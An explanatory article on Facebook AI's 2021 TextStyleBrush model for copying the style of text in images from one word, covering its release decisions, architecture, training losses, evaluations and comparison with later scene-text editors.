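# TextStyleBrush: Facebook's 2021 model for copying the style of text in images from one word

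## What did Facebook announce in June 2021, and what did it release?

TextStyleBrush is a research model that replaces words in pictures. It takes an image of one word, such as a shop sign in a photograph or a scrap of handwriting, and a new string of characters from the user. It then draws the new string with the same letterforms, colour and slant on a similar background. Facebook AI, the research division of the company now called Meta, announced the model on 11 June 2021. Meta's *AI can now emulate text style in images in one shot* (2021), the blog post announcing the model, compared it to the style brush in a word processor, which copies formatting from one passage to another.

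Scene text is text that appears in a photograph of the world, such as the words on a street sign. Scene text editing means replacing words in such a photograph while keeping their appearance. The content of a word image is the string it spells. Its style, as Facebook used the term, is everything else about how the word looks: typeface or penmanship, colour, rotation, distortion, background clutter and image noise. TextStyleBrush works on one word box at a time, which is the rectangle that marks where a word lies in the picture.

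### Why one word is so little to go on

Suppose the sample is a sign that reads BAKERY and the new word is FLORIST. The words share only the R, so the model has to work out from the six letters in BAKERY how the sign painter would have drawn F, L, O, I, S and T, then give them the right tilt, shadow and grain. A designer with the font file could type the missing letters, but a photograph doesn't include the font file, and most people's handwriting doesn't have one.

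The model also has to separate the letters from their background. The obvious method is segmentation, which labels every pixel as text or background, then lifts out the text and repaints. This works tolerably for thick painted letters, but handwriting, as Meta pointed out, is often one pixel wide or less, which leaves hardly any ink to find. Making good training data also means paying people to label both the strokes and the background.

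The lack of correct outputs to train on did the most to shape the earlier tools. A network that transforms images usually learns from pairs of inputs and correct outputs, adjusting itself until its own output is close to the correct one. For the bakery sign, the correct output would be a photograph of the same sign reading FLORIST, in the same light and from the same angle, but no such photograph exists.

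### What earlier tools required

One way around this is to generate the pairs artificially. Wu, Han and colleagues did this in *Editing Text in the Wild* (2019) to train SRNet, a scene text editor from Baidu and Huazhong University of Science and Technology. A program picked a random font, colour and distortion, rendered two different words with them, and placed each on a copy of the same background. Because the program had made every component, it could also supply the correct intermediate outputs, including the letters without a background, their skeletons, and the background without text. SRNet has three parts, one to restyle the new text, one to erase the old word and fill the gap, and one to merge the results. Each part was trained against its own correct output. The training set contained 50,000 synthetic images, and real photographs were used only for testing.

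Alibaba's *SwapText* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2020) took the same approach on a larger scale. The team generated a million training images from more than 1,500 fonts and 10,000 backgrounds, and added a component that bends the new word to match the curve or perspective of the old one. They could fine-tune that component on real photographs, but acknowledged that the whole model was "difficult to train on real images".

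A model trained on manufactured pairs learns the styles its rendering program can produce, but real images contain others. SRNet sometimes failed on rare font shapes and letters with complicated structures, which Wu and colleagues attributed to a shortage of such samples in the training data. *Scene Style Text Editing* (2023), a paper on the same task, notes more generally that both systems can train only on synthetic pairs, so they may not work as well on real images.

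In *STEFANN*, Roy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) edited one character at a time. The user marks an area of text, the software finds the outline of each character, and the user picks the character to change and names its replacement. One network draws the new letter from the shape of the old one, and a second network copies the colour across. After training on 1,000 fonts, the first network could produce any of the 26 capitals from any other. But the software finds characters by looking for separate connected shapes, so the letters must not touch, which is reasonable for printed capitals but rules out joined handwriting.

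Handwriting was a separate line of research. In *Text and Style Conditioned GAN for Generation of Offline Handwriting Lines*, Davis, Tensmeyer and colleagues (2020) trained a generator on scans of real handwriting, without synthetic pairs. In part of the training, the model rebuilt existing lines from their text and a numerical summary of the writer's style. It could then write new text, a full line at a time, in a hand close to the sample, but it couldn't be used for street signs or shop fronts.

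### What the word "first" covers

Facebook called TextStyleBrush "the first self-supervised AI model" to replace text in both scenes and handwriting in one shot. Self-supervised means that the training signals come from the data itself. The researchers had no labels describing the style of each real word and no pictures of how a new word should look in that style, but they did use ready-made networks that read text and classify fonts. One-shot means that the model needs only a single example word, and no retraining, to copy an unfamiliar style.

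Facebook's claim to be first is about combining abilities in one method that handles both scene text and handwriting, can learn from real photographs, and takes its style from one word. Earlier systems had some of these abilities, but none had them all. SRNet already worked from a single source image, STEFANN extrapolated from a single letter, and learning from real handwriting without paired examples was not new either. Researchers in this field readily claim to be first. In March 2019 Roy and colleagues believed theirs was the first work to modify text in scene images, and five months later Wu and colleagues claimed the first attempt at the level of whole words. Facebook's claim is narrower than either, and none of these four predecessors contradicts it.

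The model was a research project, with no accompanying product. Facebook proposed several uses, most of them still some way off: translating the text in a photograph while keeping its look, creating personalised messages and captions, and perhaps one day translating street signs through augmented reality, where a phone or headset overlays the translation on the live view. The technical paper adds another use, producing extra training images for software that reads text.

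That paper is Krishnan, Kovvuri and colleagues (2021), *TextStyleBrush*. Its five authors, all then at Facebook AI, are Praveen Krishnan, Rama Kovvuri, Guan Pang, Boris Vassilev and Tal Hassner. Meta's publication page gives the date as 10 June 2021, the day before the announcement, and the public preprint followed on 15 June. Facebook had said it would submit the work to a peer-reviewed journal. *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, a leading computer vision journal, accepted the paper in January 2023, according to its entry on Hassner's site. Until then, anyone citing the model's results had to cite a preprint. The final version, *TextStyleBrush* (2023), appeared on 1 July that year.

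### The paper and the dataset came out, the model did not

The blog post ended with links to the paper and to a handwriting dataset. There was no link to code or to a trained model.

The paper and its supplement list the networks layer by layer and give the weight of each term in the training objective, the learning rate, the batch size and the hardware (eight graphics processors with 16 gigabytes of memory each). A well-equipped laboratory could try to rebuild the system from this description, but it would have to write the code and assemble the training data itself, and any unstated details might matter.

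Krishnan and his co-authors had themselves been limited by other researchers' unreleased code. The paper says that SwapText's developers had not shared their code, so it gives SwapText's scores only for reference, not as a fair comparison. For SRNet, Krishnan's team had to use a third party's reimplementation. For the handwriting generator of Davis and colleagues, they could download the official code and the trained model.

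The team built the dataset, Imgur5K, because it needed handwriting in many styles and found the existing collections too uniform. The best known, IAM, consists of 1,539 scanned forms on which 657 people copied out English passages printed at the top of the page, 115,320 words in all. Two other commonly used collections each contain mostly one person's handwriting. So the researchers went to Imgur, an image-hosting site, and selected publicly posted pictures connected with online handwriting communities, whose members share photographs of unusual scripts. Up to five annotators drew boxes around the words in each image and transcribed them. The team averaged the boxes and kept the transcription on which most annotators agreed.

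The resulting dataset contained 135,375 handwritten English words by about 5,300 writers, in styles from hasty scrawl to expert calligraphy. *AttentionHTR* (2022), a handwriting recognition paper from outside Facebook, reports that it has eight times as many writers as IAM and twice the vocabulary, but only 1.2 times as many words. The gain was therefore almost entirely in variety, which a model needs to learn style.

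Facebook later enlarged the public set to 8,177 page images and 230,573 words to help research on handwriting recognition, according to Ecosyste.ms' *IMGUR5K Handwriting Dataset*, a directory entry that reproduces Facebook's documentation. Yasin and Zesch (2026), in *Show, don't tell*, tested four text-reading systems on Imgur5K and IAM to see whether any could support automatic feedback on pupils' handwriting. Three of the four located words less accurately on Imgur5K than on IAM, and three of the four misread more characters there. Google's commercial service, the most accurate reader of the four, got 3% of characters wrong on IAM and 8% on Imgur5K. Yasin and Zesch say the enlarged set has nearly 5,300 writers, but that figure matches the count for the original set. The original had roughly one writer per image, so the true number is probably a good deal higher now.

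Facebook published links to the images rather than the images themselves, along with the annotations and a script that downloads each image and checks that it has not changed since the annotators saw it. Imgur or the person who uploaded an image can remove it, so the collection can shrink over time, and two teams that download it in different years may get different data. The licence permits only non-commercial use.

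### The reasons Facebook gave

Facebook presented publishing the research as a safety measure. It used "deepfake text" to mean realistic text that a model forges inside an image, not machine-written prose, and called such attacks an emerging challenge. Its blog post drew an analogy with fake faces, which researchers had studied openly while sharing benchmark data for detecting them, including Facebook's own Deepfake Detection Challenge dataset. The post argued that if researchers could likewise "get ahead of adversaries" in building text forgery, they could learn to detect it and build defences. Facebook's *AI Can Now Copy Text Style in Images*, a shorter version for the company's newsroom, repeats this reasoning almost word for word.

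In the paper's conclusion, the five researchers acknowledged that others could misuse the method for misinformation, as with deepfake faces. They called it "imperative" to publish the method's abilities so that work on detection could begin. They suggested that the method could generate training examples for detectors, and hoped that regulators and educators would take up the subject.

This is a sensible argument for publishing the idea, but it fits less well with what Facebook released. A team that wants to train a detector on TextStyleBrush forgeries needs a large number of them, and without the model, it has to recreate TextStyleBrush before it can generate any.

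Facebook did not explain in either post or in the paper why it didn't release the code. The explanation in circulation comes from the press. Social Media Today reported that Facebook was aware of the risks and that this was partly why it had released the paper without open-sourcing the code. The Facebook statement it quoted in support, about spurring research to pre-empt deepfake text attacks, explains only why the company published the research. TechRadar's *Facebook's new AI project* also linked the paper's release to the dangers, but qualified the link with "perhaps". Gizmodo's *Facebook Unveils AI Model That Copies Text Style From Images* and Engadget's *Facebook AI can mimic text styles* both raised the possibility of misuse but did not mention the missing code.

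The company has not publicly confirmed this motive, which is Social Media Today's interpretation. It is plausible, but companies also withhold research code for more ordinary reasons, such as its commercial value or the work of cleaning it up. Withholding code out of caution was also not the custom in the field. Davis and colleagues had considered the risk of forgery the year before and published their code anyway. They judged the concern minor because their method did not aim at signatures and could produce only digital images, not physical documents.

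## How does the model learn a style from a single word?

Krishnan and colleagues designed TextStyleBrush for tasks such as changing the word on a photographed sign from EARTH to CLOUD while keeping its style. The model consists of seven neural networks. Four of them make the new image: a style encoder, a content encoder, a mapping network and a generator. The other three, a discriminator, a text recogniser and a typeface classifier, are used only during training, to score the generator's output.

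### From a photograph to 512 numbers

An encoder is a network that turns an image into numbers that another network can use. The style encoder takes a 256-by-256-pixel crop of the photograph, which contains EARTH and some of its surroundings, and the coordinates of the word box. The encoder, a modified version of the standard image-recognition network ResNet34, converts the crop into a 16-by-16 grid with 512 numbers in each cell. A final step pools the part of the grid inside the word box into a single list of 512 numbers. This list is the only information about the sign that reaches the generator.

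A square crop that includes some of the word's surroundings avoids the distortion of squeezing the word itself into a square. It also gives the encoder more of the background to work from. Training determines what the 512 numbers represent, rather than people assigning them meanings such as "red" or "slanted". This suits the problem because nobody can list all the possible styles in advance.

The content encoder processes the word CLOUD. A program first draws the word in a plain font, Verily Serif Mono, on a white background, so both encoders take images and can have nearly the same design. The content encoder's output keeps the word's layout, however, because the C has to come out on the left and the D on the right. The output is a grid of 4 by 16 cells with 512 numbers in each, or 32,768 numbers in all.

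The style list is 64 times smaller and has no layout, so it has little room to store the old word's spelling. *STEPS* (Thiebaut, Hirschkind and colleagues, 2026), a newer text editor from the games company Roblox, uses a narrow style code for the same reason.

### The two changes to StyleGAN2

The generator adapts StyleGAN2, an image generator from Nvidia. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) trained it on photographs of faces, cars, cats and other subjects. StyleGAN2 starts with the same small grid of numbers for every picture and enlarges it in stages. At each stage, a style vector (a list of numbers) strengthens some visual features and weakens others. That vector comes from random numbers, so each run gives a different picture, and the user can't directly ask for a particular one.

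Krishnan's team replaced both of StyleGAN2's inputs, using the content grid for CLOUD instead of the fixed starting grid and the style numbers from the photograph instead of the random ones. The team also removed the random noise that StyleGAN2 adds at each layer to produce incidental detail, such as the exact position of each hair. The same photograph and the same new word should therefore always give the same picture, and the 512 style numbers have to encode any grain or dirt on the sign.

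The second change deals with scale. A word's style includes broad properties, such as tilt and perspective distortion, and very small ones, such as serifs or the wobble of a pen. A generator that got only the broad properties right would produce a correctly tilted word in a generic typeface.

Earlier work had given good evidence that different layers of such a generator control different scales. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, the paper that introduced StyleGAN, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) generated pairs of faces and copied part of the style of one into the other. Styles for the coarsest layers carried over pose, face shape and glasses, while those for the finest layers carried over mainly the colour scheme and fine texture. By analogy, the tilt of EARTH should depend mostly on the early, coarse layers of the text generator, and the edges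 of its serifs on the late, fine ones. The analogy is loose because Krishnan and colleagues count colour among the broad properties of a word, whereas in the faces it came mostly from the fine layers.

The mapping network turns the 512 style numbers into vectors that control the generator's layers. It rescales the numbers to a standard size and passes them through two layers, the second of which outputs 7,680 numbers, or 15 vectors of 512. The generator has five stages, and the picture's height and width double from each stage to the next, growing from 4 by 16 to 64 by 256 pixels. The generator's 19 layers share the 15 vectors because the last layer of each stage uses the same vector as the first layer of the next.

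In StyleGAN2, a style vector acts on a layer by scaling the layer's weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

w′ᵢⱼₖ = sᵢ · wᵢⱼₖ

Here i labels an incoming feature, j an outgoing feature and k a position in the layer's small window of pixels. The scale sᵢ comes from the style. If feature i responds to dark diagonal edges, a larger sᵢ increases their effect on the result. The layer then divides the weights for each outgoing feature by their overall size, so that a strong style doesn't make the values passed to later layers too large.

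The main text of the TextStyleBrush paper says the vectors enter through adaptive instance normalisation, the first StyleGAN's method, which rescales the features themselves. Nvidia had dropped that method because it left blobs like water droplets in the pictures. The supplement instead describes scaled weights, and it is probably the better guide to what the team built because it sets out the network layer by layer.

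### The soft mask

Along with the picture of CLOUD, the generator draws a soft mask, which gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the text rather than the background. A pixel in the middle of a painted stroke should get a value near 1, a pixel of bare wall a value near 0, and a pixel on the blurred edge of a letter a value in between. Each stage of the generator makes its own mask from the picture so far and the previous stage's mask.

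The model learns to make correct masks without being given examples, because its training score depends on whether the text recogniser can read the word from both the mask and the picture. Marking the wrong pixels would make the mask illegible and worsen the training score.

### Training on a word with a right answer and a word without one

For each training photograph, the generator draws two words in the same style. One is the word already on the sign, EARTH, for which the photograph itself is the right answer. The other is a new word, CLOUD, for which no right answer exists. Training then adjusts the networks to reduce a single number, the loss, which adds up everything wrong with the drawings:

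ℓ = ℓ_D + λ₄·ℓ_R + ℓ_type + λ₅·ℓ_rec + λ₆·ℓ_cyc

The style term has three parts of its own:

ℓ_type = λ₁·ℓ_per + λ₂·ℓ_tex + λ₃·ℓ_emb

The λs are weights, which the team chose by experiment.

| Term | What it penalises | What it scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ_D | Looking artificial | Either word; needs no matching photograph | 1 |
| ℓ_R | Being hard to read | EARTH, CLOUD and both masks | λ₄ = 1 |
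| ℓ_per | Differing from the photograph in local visual features | EARTH | λ₁ = 1 |
| ℓ_tex | Differing in texture | EARTH | λ₂ = 500 |
| ℓ_emb | Differing in typeface | EARTH | λ₃ = 1 |
| ℓ_rec | Differing pixel by pixel | EARTH | λ₅ = 10 |
| ℓ_cyc | Differing after a second drawing, from the output's own style | EARTH, drawn again | λ₆ = 1 |

A discriminator network learns to tell real word images from generated ones, while the generator learns to make images realistic enough to fool it. The discriminator takes one image and returns one score. The team kept two stabilising penalties from StyleGAN2. One discourages the discriminator's score from changing too sharply when a real image changes slightly. The other encourages the generator to change the image by roughly equal amounts for equal-sized steps in the style numbers.

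To measure legibility, the text recogniser reads each generated image, and a cross-entropy loss compares its reading with the intended string, one character at a time. The loss for each character is the negative logarithm of the probability that the recogniser gives to the correct letter. In an invented example, the L of CLOUD looks like an I, so the recogniser gives the correct letter a probability of 0.9 for C, O, U and D, but only 0.2 for L. The loss is about 0.11 for each of the four clear letters and 1.61 for the L, which averages to about 0.41 over the word. If the generator adds a proper foot to the L and its probability rises to 0.8, the loss for that letter falls to 0.22 and the average to 0.13. The L accounted for most of the original loss, so improving it had the most effect.

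The style-match loss uses a typeface classifier, a network trained to identify the font in a word image. It compares the classifier's internal responses to the drawn EARTH with its responses to the photographed EARTH. The loss doesn't use the classifier's final answer, so the font on the sign need not be one the classifier was trained on. The perceptual part, ℓ_per, compares responses position by position at five depths in the network. The texture part, ℓ_tex, ignores position and compares which features tend to occur together, using a table of products called a Gram matrix. These two parts mostly capture the sign's background and surface. The embedding part, ℓ_emb, compares the responses just before the classifier's final answer, where the differences between fonts should be clearest.

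The terms are in different units, so the weight of 500 on texture does not make it 500 times as important as typeface. Wu and colleagues had used the same perceptual and texture formulas in SRNet, also with weights of 1 and 500, but their comparison network was trained on photographs of everyday objects, whereas Facebook's was trained on fonts.

The **reconstruction** term measures the difference in brightness and colour at each pixel between the drawn EARTH and the photograph, using the soft mask to score text and background separately. This matters because a thin pen line may cover only a few hundred of the 16,384 pixels in a 64 by 256 word image. If all the pixels were averaged together, the generator could draw the line badly with little effect on the loss.

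Training also includes reconstructing the word from the style of the model's own output. The training program puts the drawn EARTH back into its surroundings and runs the style encoder on the result. The generator then draws EARTH again from the new style numbers, and the loss measures how much this second drawing differs from the original photograph. If the first drawing had lost the sign's colour or slant, the second could not recover it.

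Training leaves the recogniser and the typeface classifier unchanged and adjusts the other five networks together. If the recogniser changed along with the generator, it might just become better at reading bad lettering.

### Why CLOUD should come out in the right style

No term in the loss compares the style of CLOUD with the style of the sign. The new word has to be legible and look real, but the discriminator receives only the picture, so a convincing CLOUD in the wrong typeface would not increase the loss.

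The style carries over indirectly, through a generator that draws both words from the same style numbers. The generator must use those numbers to reproduce the photographed EARTH, and it must take the spelling from the content grid to make CLOUD legible. Keeping style and spelling separate is presumably the easiest way to do both, in which case whatever makes EARTH look right also applies to CLOUD. The small size of the style list also encourages this separation. The separation is reasonable to expect, but the loss does not guarantee it.

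Later researchers found more direct checks on style. *Recognition-Synergistic Scene Text Editing* (2025) first trains on synthetic pairs, then edits each word in real photographs twice. For example, it would change EARTH to CLOUD and then back to EARTH. A style error in CLOUD can then show up as a difference between the final image and the original photograph. TextStyleBrush's own loop can't reveal such an error because it never passes through the new word. *Real In, Real Out* (2026) makes a training pair from each real image by cropping it and shuffling its columns. The shuffled copy is unreadable but keeps its style, and the model learns to restore the original from it.

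### How self-supervised is it?

Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), an essay by the company's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and his colleague Ishan Misra, describes self-supervised learning as training a model "without relying on labels". The usual example is to hide a word in a sentence and train a model to predict it. Facebook published the essay three months before it announced TextStyleBrush.

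Part of TextStyleBrush fits this definition. The photograph of EARTH is both the style sample and the right answer for the first drawing, and the masks need no labels at all. But the training also depends on three sources of labelled data:

- Every real training word comes with its box and its correct transcription. Without the transcription, the program could not give the content encoder the word EARTH to draw, and the photograph would be useless as a right answer.
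- The recogniser is a ready-made model from Baek, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *What Is Wrong With Scene Text Recognition Model Comparisons?*, who trained their models on 14.4 million synthetic word images with known spellings.
- The typeface classifier learned from about 250,000 synthetic words in about 2,000 typefaces, each with the name of its font. These are style labels, though not for any real photograph.

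The synthetic images didn't need labelling by hand, because the program that draws each word is given its spelling and font. People had to transcribe the words in real photographs. Besides Imgur5K, Krishnan's team labelled the words in TextVQA, a public collection of more than 28,000 photographs.

The model learns style by self-supervision, but the paper states that training also requires the true text of each word, which is a form of supervision. Meta's blog post, after its main claim, limits the term "self-supervised" to "learning styles and segmentation". The survey *Visual Text Meets Low-level Vision* (2024) also uses the term in this narrower sense, to mean that the method needs no examples of the target style. Others in the field use it just as loosely. Thiebaut and colleagues call their own training self-supervised although it needs the text and bounding box of every word, which they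 usually get from text-reading software.

The technology news site VentureBeat went further and called the system "unsupervised", saying it learned from data with no predefined categories or labels. That is wrong, since every training word had a transcription. LeCun and Misra had also advised against the term because it suggests learning with no supervision at all.

### Using the finished model

After training, only the four drawing networks are needed. The user supplies the photograph, a box around EARTH (which text-detection software can find) and the new word, CLOUD. A program renders CLOUD in the plain font, the two encoders process their images, and the generator draws the word and its mask in a single pass.

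During training, the plain-font image always has the same width. When the model is used, the image can be as wide as the new word requires, so the sign could be changed to a long word such as CLOUDBURST. The height stays at 64 pixels, so a word that fills a large part of a high-resolution photograph would need enlarging afterwards and would probably look soft.

The result is still a separate rectangle, and pasting it over EARTH would leave a visible edge wherever its background differed even slightly from the wall. To hide the join, Krishnan's team used the mask to handle text and background separately and applied Poisson blending, a technique that Pérez, Gangnet and Blake, in *Poisson Image Editing*, published in 2003. The method keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels in the pasted patch, which is where the shapes of the letters are, and lets the absolute brightness and colour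 shift. It chooses the new pixel values f to minimise

Σ [(f_p − f_q) − (g_p − g_q)]²

where g is the generated patch and the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels p and q. Along the border, f must equal the photograph. If the patch is slightly too dark all the way round its edge, the whole patch becomes lighter by the same amount and the letters keep their contrast.

Colour can also bleed into the patch from its border. Pérez and colleagues showed that this happens when an object in the photograph touches the patch's edge, as the sign's frame might if the box around EARTH clipped it. Thiebaut and colleagues blame blending for visible flaws in editors that, like TextStyleBrush, draw each word as a separate patch. Their own system works with the whole image but still uses Poisson blending to put the edited words back.

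## How well did it work, and how does it compare with later systems?

A model that edits text in images is hard to train and test because nobody has a photograph of the same sign with the new word on it. In 2021 Krishnan and colleagues therefore relied mostly on indirect tests. They ran text-reading software on the new words, asked people whether the images looked real, and compared sets of generated handwriting with sets of real handwriting. They could check an output against the correct answer only when they used synthetic images.

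### New words that were easier to read than the real ones

For the reading test, TextStyleBrush copied styles from three public collections of photographs. ICDAR 2013 has mostly large, clear words. ICDAR 2015 is harder, with many low-resolution and distorted words, and TextVQA has the most varied styles. A text recogniser read each generated word, and only an exact match counted as correct. The team also ran the recogniser on the original words in the photographs.

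| Words read correctly (%) | ICDAR 2013 | ICDAR 2015 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 92.3 | 77.6 | 50.3 |
| SRNet | 49.8 | 23.4 | 30.3 |
| TextStyleBrush | 97.2 | 97.6 | 95.0 |

TextStyleBrush beat SRNet by a wide margin, but its words were also easier to read than those in the real photographs. The recogniser could read 95% of the generated words and only half of the real ones in TextVQA. This is a concern because a faithful copy of a blurred sign would be blurred too, and about as hard to read. Some of the gap might exist because the new words were easier than the originals, but 45 points is a lot to explain that way. The model was probably tidying up the lettering as it copied it.

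TextStyleBrush could be expected to score well, because the test used the same recogniser that Krishnan's team had used to reward legibility in training. A high score therefore shows that the training worked, but not that the new word matches the sign's style. A generator that drew every word in plain black capitals would probably also score very well. SRNet was trained without a recogniser, so it was at a disadvantage on this test.

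Later work on handwriting gives some idea of how much this kind of training can weaken style copying. In *Beyond Isolated Words*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues trained their generator, DiffBrush, with and without feedback from a recogniser. To avoid a circular test, they trained a separate text reader on the generated images and tested it on real handwriting. The feedback cut that reader's character error rate from 55% to 17%. But it also increased the distance between the generated style and the writer's real style from 1.47 to 1.67, on a measure designed for handwriting, and made the letters plainer and more regular. DiffBrush is a very different model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to TextStyleBrush.

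A fairer reading test would use a recogniser that played no part in training, but only one later paper appears to have run such a test on TextStyleBrush. *Global-Local Aware Scene Text Editing* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared it with SRNet and other editors on 2,000 real images, using a recogniser called CRNN. CRNN correctly recognised 74.6% of SRNet's new words and only 58.7% of TextStyleBrush's, reversing their 2021 order.

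This comparison is inconclusive. Facebook had not released the model, so Yang and colleagues presumably tested a reimplementation, which may well have been worse than the original. They don't say whose it was. Their own editor, GLASTE, scored highest at 83.7%, but they had trained it against CRNN, which gave it the same advantage TextStyleBrush had in 2021.

### Eight people's judgement

Krishnan's team also ran a user study with eight participants. As style samples, they used 60 word images of scene text from ICDAR 2013 and 60 of handwriting from IAM, with each handwriting sample by a different writer. In one task, participants saw real and generated words in random order and sorted them into originals and fakes.

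Participants took TextStyleBrush's scene text for real 58.88% of the time, compared with 28.64% for SRNet. For handwriting, they took TextStyleBrush's output for real 65.76% of the time, compared with 37.45% for the generator by Davis and colleagues. They recognised real images as real about 87% of the time in both domains, so the generated words were still less convincing than real ones. In a second task, participants saw a style sample next to the outputs of two systems and chose the more realistic output. They chose TextStyleBrush's about 78% of the time, both against SRNet and against the Davis generator.

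I̶t is hard to put gaps of nearly 30 points down to chance, even with so few people.

The study also had only eight participants, too few to show how the general public would do. The published results are averages, which leave out how much the participants differed. Participants judged single words rather than whole edited photographs, where a pasted patch might be easier to notice. The second task was about realism, so nobody directly rated how closely the new word matched the style of the old one.

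The choice of systems also affects the comparison. SRNet was run using a third party's code, and Davis and colleagues had built their generator for whole lines of writing, not single words. However, their generator received a full line as its style sample, while TextStyleBrush received only one word.

### Handwriting in bulk

The other handwriting test used the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network called Inception-v3 turns each image into a list of numbers. For each set, a program computes the average list, μ, and the covariance, Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. The distance is

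FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

where r stands for the real images, g for the generated ones, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and two sets with the same average and covariance score zero.

On single words from IAM, TextStyleBrush scored 44.68 and Davis and colleagues' generator scored 104.95 (lower is better). TextStyleBrush did almost as well on the far more varied handwriting of Imgur5K, scoring 47.37, but Krishnan's team didn't test any competing system on that dataset.

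The IAM comparison put the older system at a disadvantage. Davis and colleagues had reported an FID of 20.65 for it on full lines from IAM. On single words from a different collection, it scored 37.60, while two generators trained on words scored about 24. It was also no longer the strongest system available. Two months before the TextStyleBrush paper, *Handwriting Transformers* (2021) had reported better results than Davis and colleagues' system in all four of its test settings, although it needed several samples of each person's writing.

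FID scores from different papers are not comparable, because small changes in the procedure have large effects. *GANwriting* (2020) reported scores of 120 to 131 for its own generator, and 90.43 even for real handwriting. *WordStylist* (2023) reported 29.94 for the same generator. It also cautioned that FID is less reliable for handwriting, since the network it uses was trained on natural images.

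A more basic problem with using FID to judge style is that a model could give every writer somebody else's handwriting and still score well, because the set as a whole could look right. *GANwriting* reduced this problem by computing the distance separately for each writer and averaging the results, but Krishnan's team compared whole sets. Their FID is therefore good evidence that the words look like handwriting in general, but weaker evidence that they look like the sample.

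The 2025 retest by Yang and colleagues supports the claim of realism for scene text, although its legibility results were unfavorable to TextStyleBrush. The new words TextStyleBrush generated had an FID of 28.6, better than SRNet's 46.2 and not far behind GLASTE's 24.4.

### Which parts of the design helped

Krishnan and colleagues tested what each component contributed by training versions of the model with parts missing, a procedure called ablation. They used synthetic images for this because a program could draw the correct image for each new word.

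| Version | Mean squared error | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.0196 | 79.49 |
| Without the soft mask | 0.0172 | 90.67 |
| With style at a single scale | 0.0199 | 87.68 |
| Without the typeface classifier's losses | 0.0162 | 99.45 |

The typeface losses improved FID by 20 points, the mask by 11 and multi-scale style by 8. The ordinary reconstruction loss helped more, lowering FID from 165 to 87 when added to a version trained only for realism and legibility. Without it, that version's outputs looked realistic but did not match the source's style.

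The ranking is different under mean squared error, the average squared difference between each pixel and the correct one. The model does better on this measure without the mask or the typeface losses, and the same is true for SSIM and PSNR, two other measures that compare images directly.

Krishnan's team attributed this to a bias in favour of blur. Suppose a thin black stroke should fill the left of two pixels and leave the right one white. If the model draws a sharp stroke one pixel too far right, both pixels are wrong and the squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. If it smears grey over both, the error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, although the result looks worse. The team considered FID more reliable and closer to their own visual impressions.

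The reasoning that pixel measures favour blurry images is sound, but the researchers' check on it is confusing. They blurred the outputs and reported a "drop in performance" on those measures. Taken literally, that is the opposite of what a bias towards blur should produce. They also gave no margins of error, so the smaller differences in the table may not mean much.

### Where it failed

The model had trouble with metallic lettering, which was rare in its training data, and with words whose letters had different colours. The second problem probably arose because the model used a single list of numbers to describe the style of the whole word. In handwriting, it struggled with elaborate calligraphy and sometimes got the slant wrong or failed to join letters that the writer would have joined. Some letters came out blurred, mostly when the sample word had fewer than three characters.

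Krishnan and colleagues noted that the model spelled the word correctly in all their examples of failure on scene text. This fits the reading test, since the model kept the word legible but failed to copy the style when it could not do both. They suspected that the handwriting failures were partly due to the recogniser, which had been trained only on scene text, and suggested training one on handwriting instead.

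The retest by Yang and colleagues also found that TextStyleBrush missed 3D effects and struggled when the new text was much shorter or longer than the old. When the new text was a single letter, CRNN read TextStyleBrush's output correctly only 1.1% of the time, compared with 33.5% for SRNet's. At ten letters, the figures were 12.2% and 32.4%. The original TextStyleBrush could widen its image to fit a long word, but it is unclear whether the version in this test could.

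Even successful outputs were only 64 pixels high. Engadget wrote in 2021 that, in Facebook's own example, it was "still fairly clear that the AI has stepped in".

### Real right answers, and a change of method

SRNet and TextStyleBrush both use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs a generator with a discriminator. Most newer editors instead use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To make a new image, a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by inputs such as the desired text and a style sample.

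*TextCtrl* (2024), which introduced a diffusion editor of the same name, attributes the GANs' trouble with unfamiliar styles partly to their limited capacity. Diffusion models had other problems, especially spelling mistakes and styles that drifted from the original. *Calligrapher* (2025) found that FLUX-fill, a general model for filling in parts of an image, spelled competently but was inconsistent in style. Legibility and style therefore need to be tested separately.

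Qu, Tan and colleagues knew of no public test set for editing text in images when they introduced an editor called MOSTEL in *Exploring Stroke-Level Modifications for Scene Text Editing* (2022), so they released two. One contained synthetic pairs. The other contained real images with a new word assigned to each, but no pictures of the correct result.

*TextCtrl* introduced ScenePair, a test set that allows edited images to be compared with real ones. It contains 1,280 pairs of word images matched for style, background and length. The pairs come from words that appear together on a sign, since these often share a style and a background. If a shop front reads FRESH BREAD, a model can change FRESH to BREAD, and the real BREAD next to it shows roughly how the result should look.

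On ScenePair, a recogniser read 84.67% of TextCtrl's words correctly, against 37.69% for MOSTEL and 17.84% for SRNet. TextCtrl also came closest to the real target images on every measure of visual quality. Yang and colleagues had reported 74.6% for SRNet, which shows how much these percentages depend on the images and the recogniser. The *TextCtrl* team cited TextStyleBrush but did not test it. They also warned that the usual measures, which compare either pixels or a network's features, are still poor tests of whether two words share a style.

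ScenePair is a test set, and TextCtrl was trained on 200,000 synthetic pairs. Real pairs remain scarce, but newer systems need fewer of them. The editor in *Self-Prompting Diffusion Transformer for Open-Vocabulary Scene Text Edit via In-Context Learning* is first trained with self-supervision on a large collection, then refined on a small set of paired images.

TextStyleBrush's training had no loss that compared the new word's style with the sample's. *StyleTextGen* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by applying a similar texture loss to the lettering of the generated text and the style sample, which can contain different words. Its system can also transfer a style between English and Chinese. The paper lists TextStyleBrush among the editors that cannot take a style from a separate image, which seems unfair, since Krishnan's team had used one handwritten word to generate a whole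 new sentence in its style.

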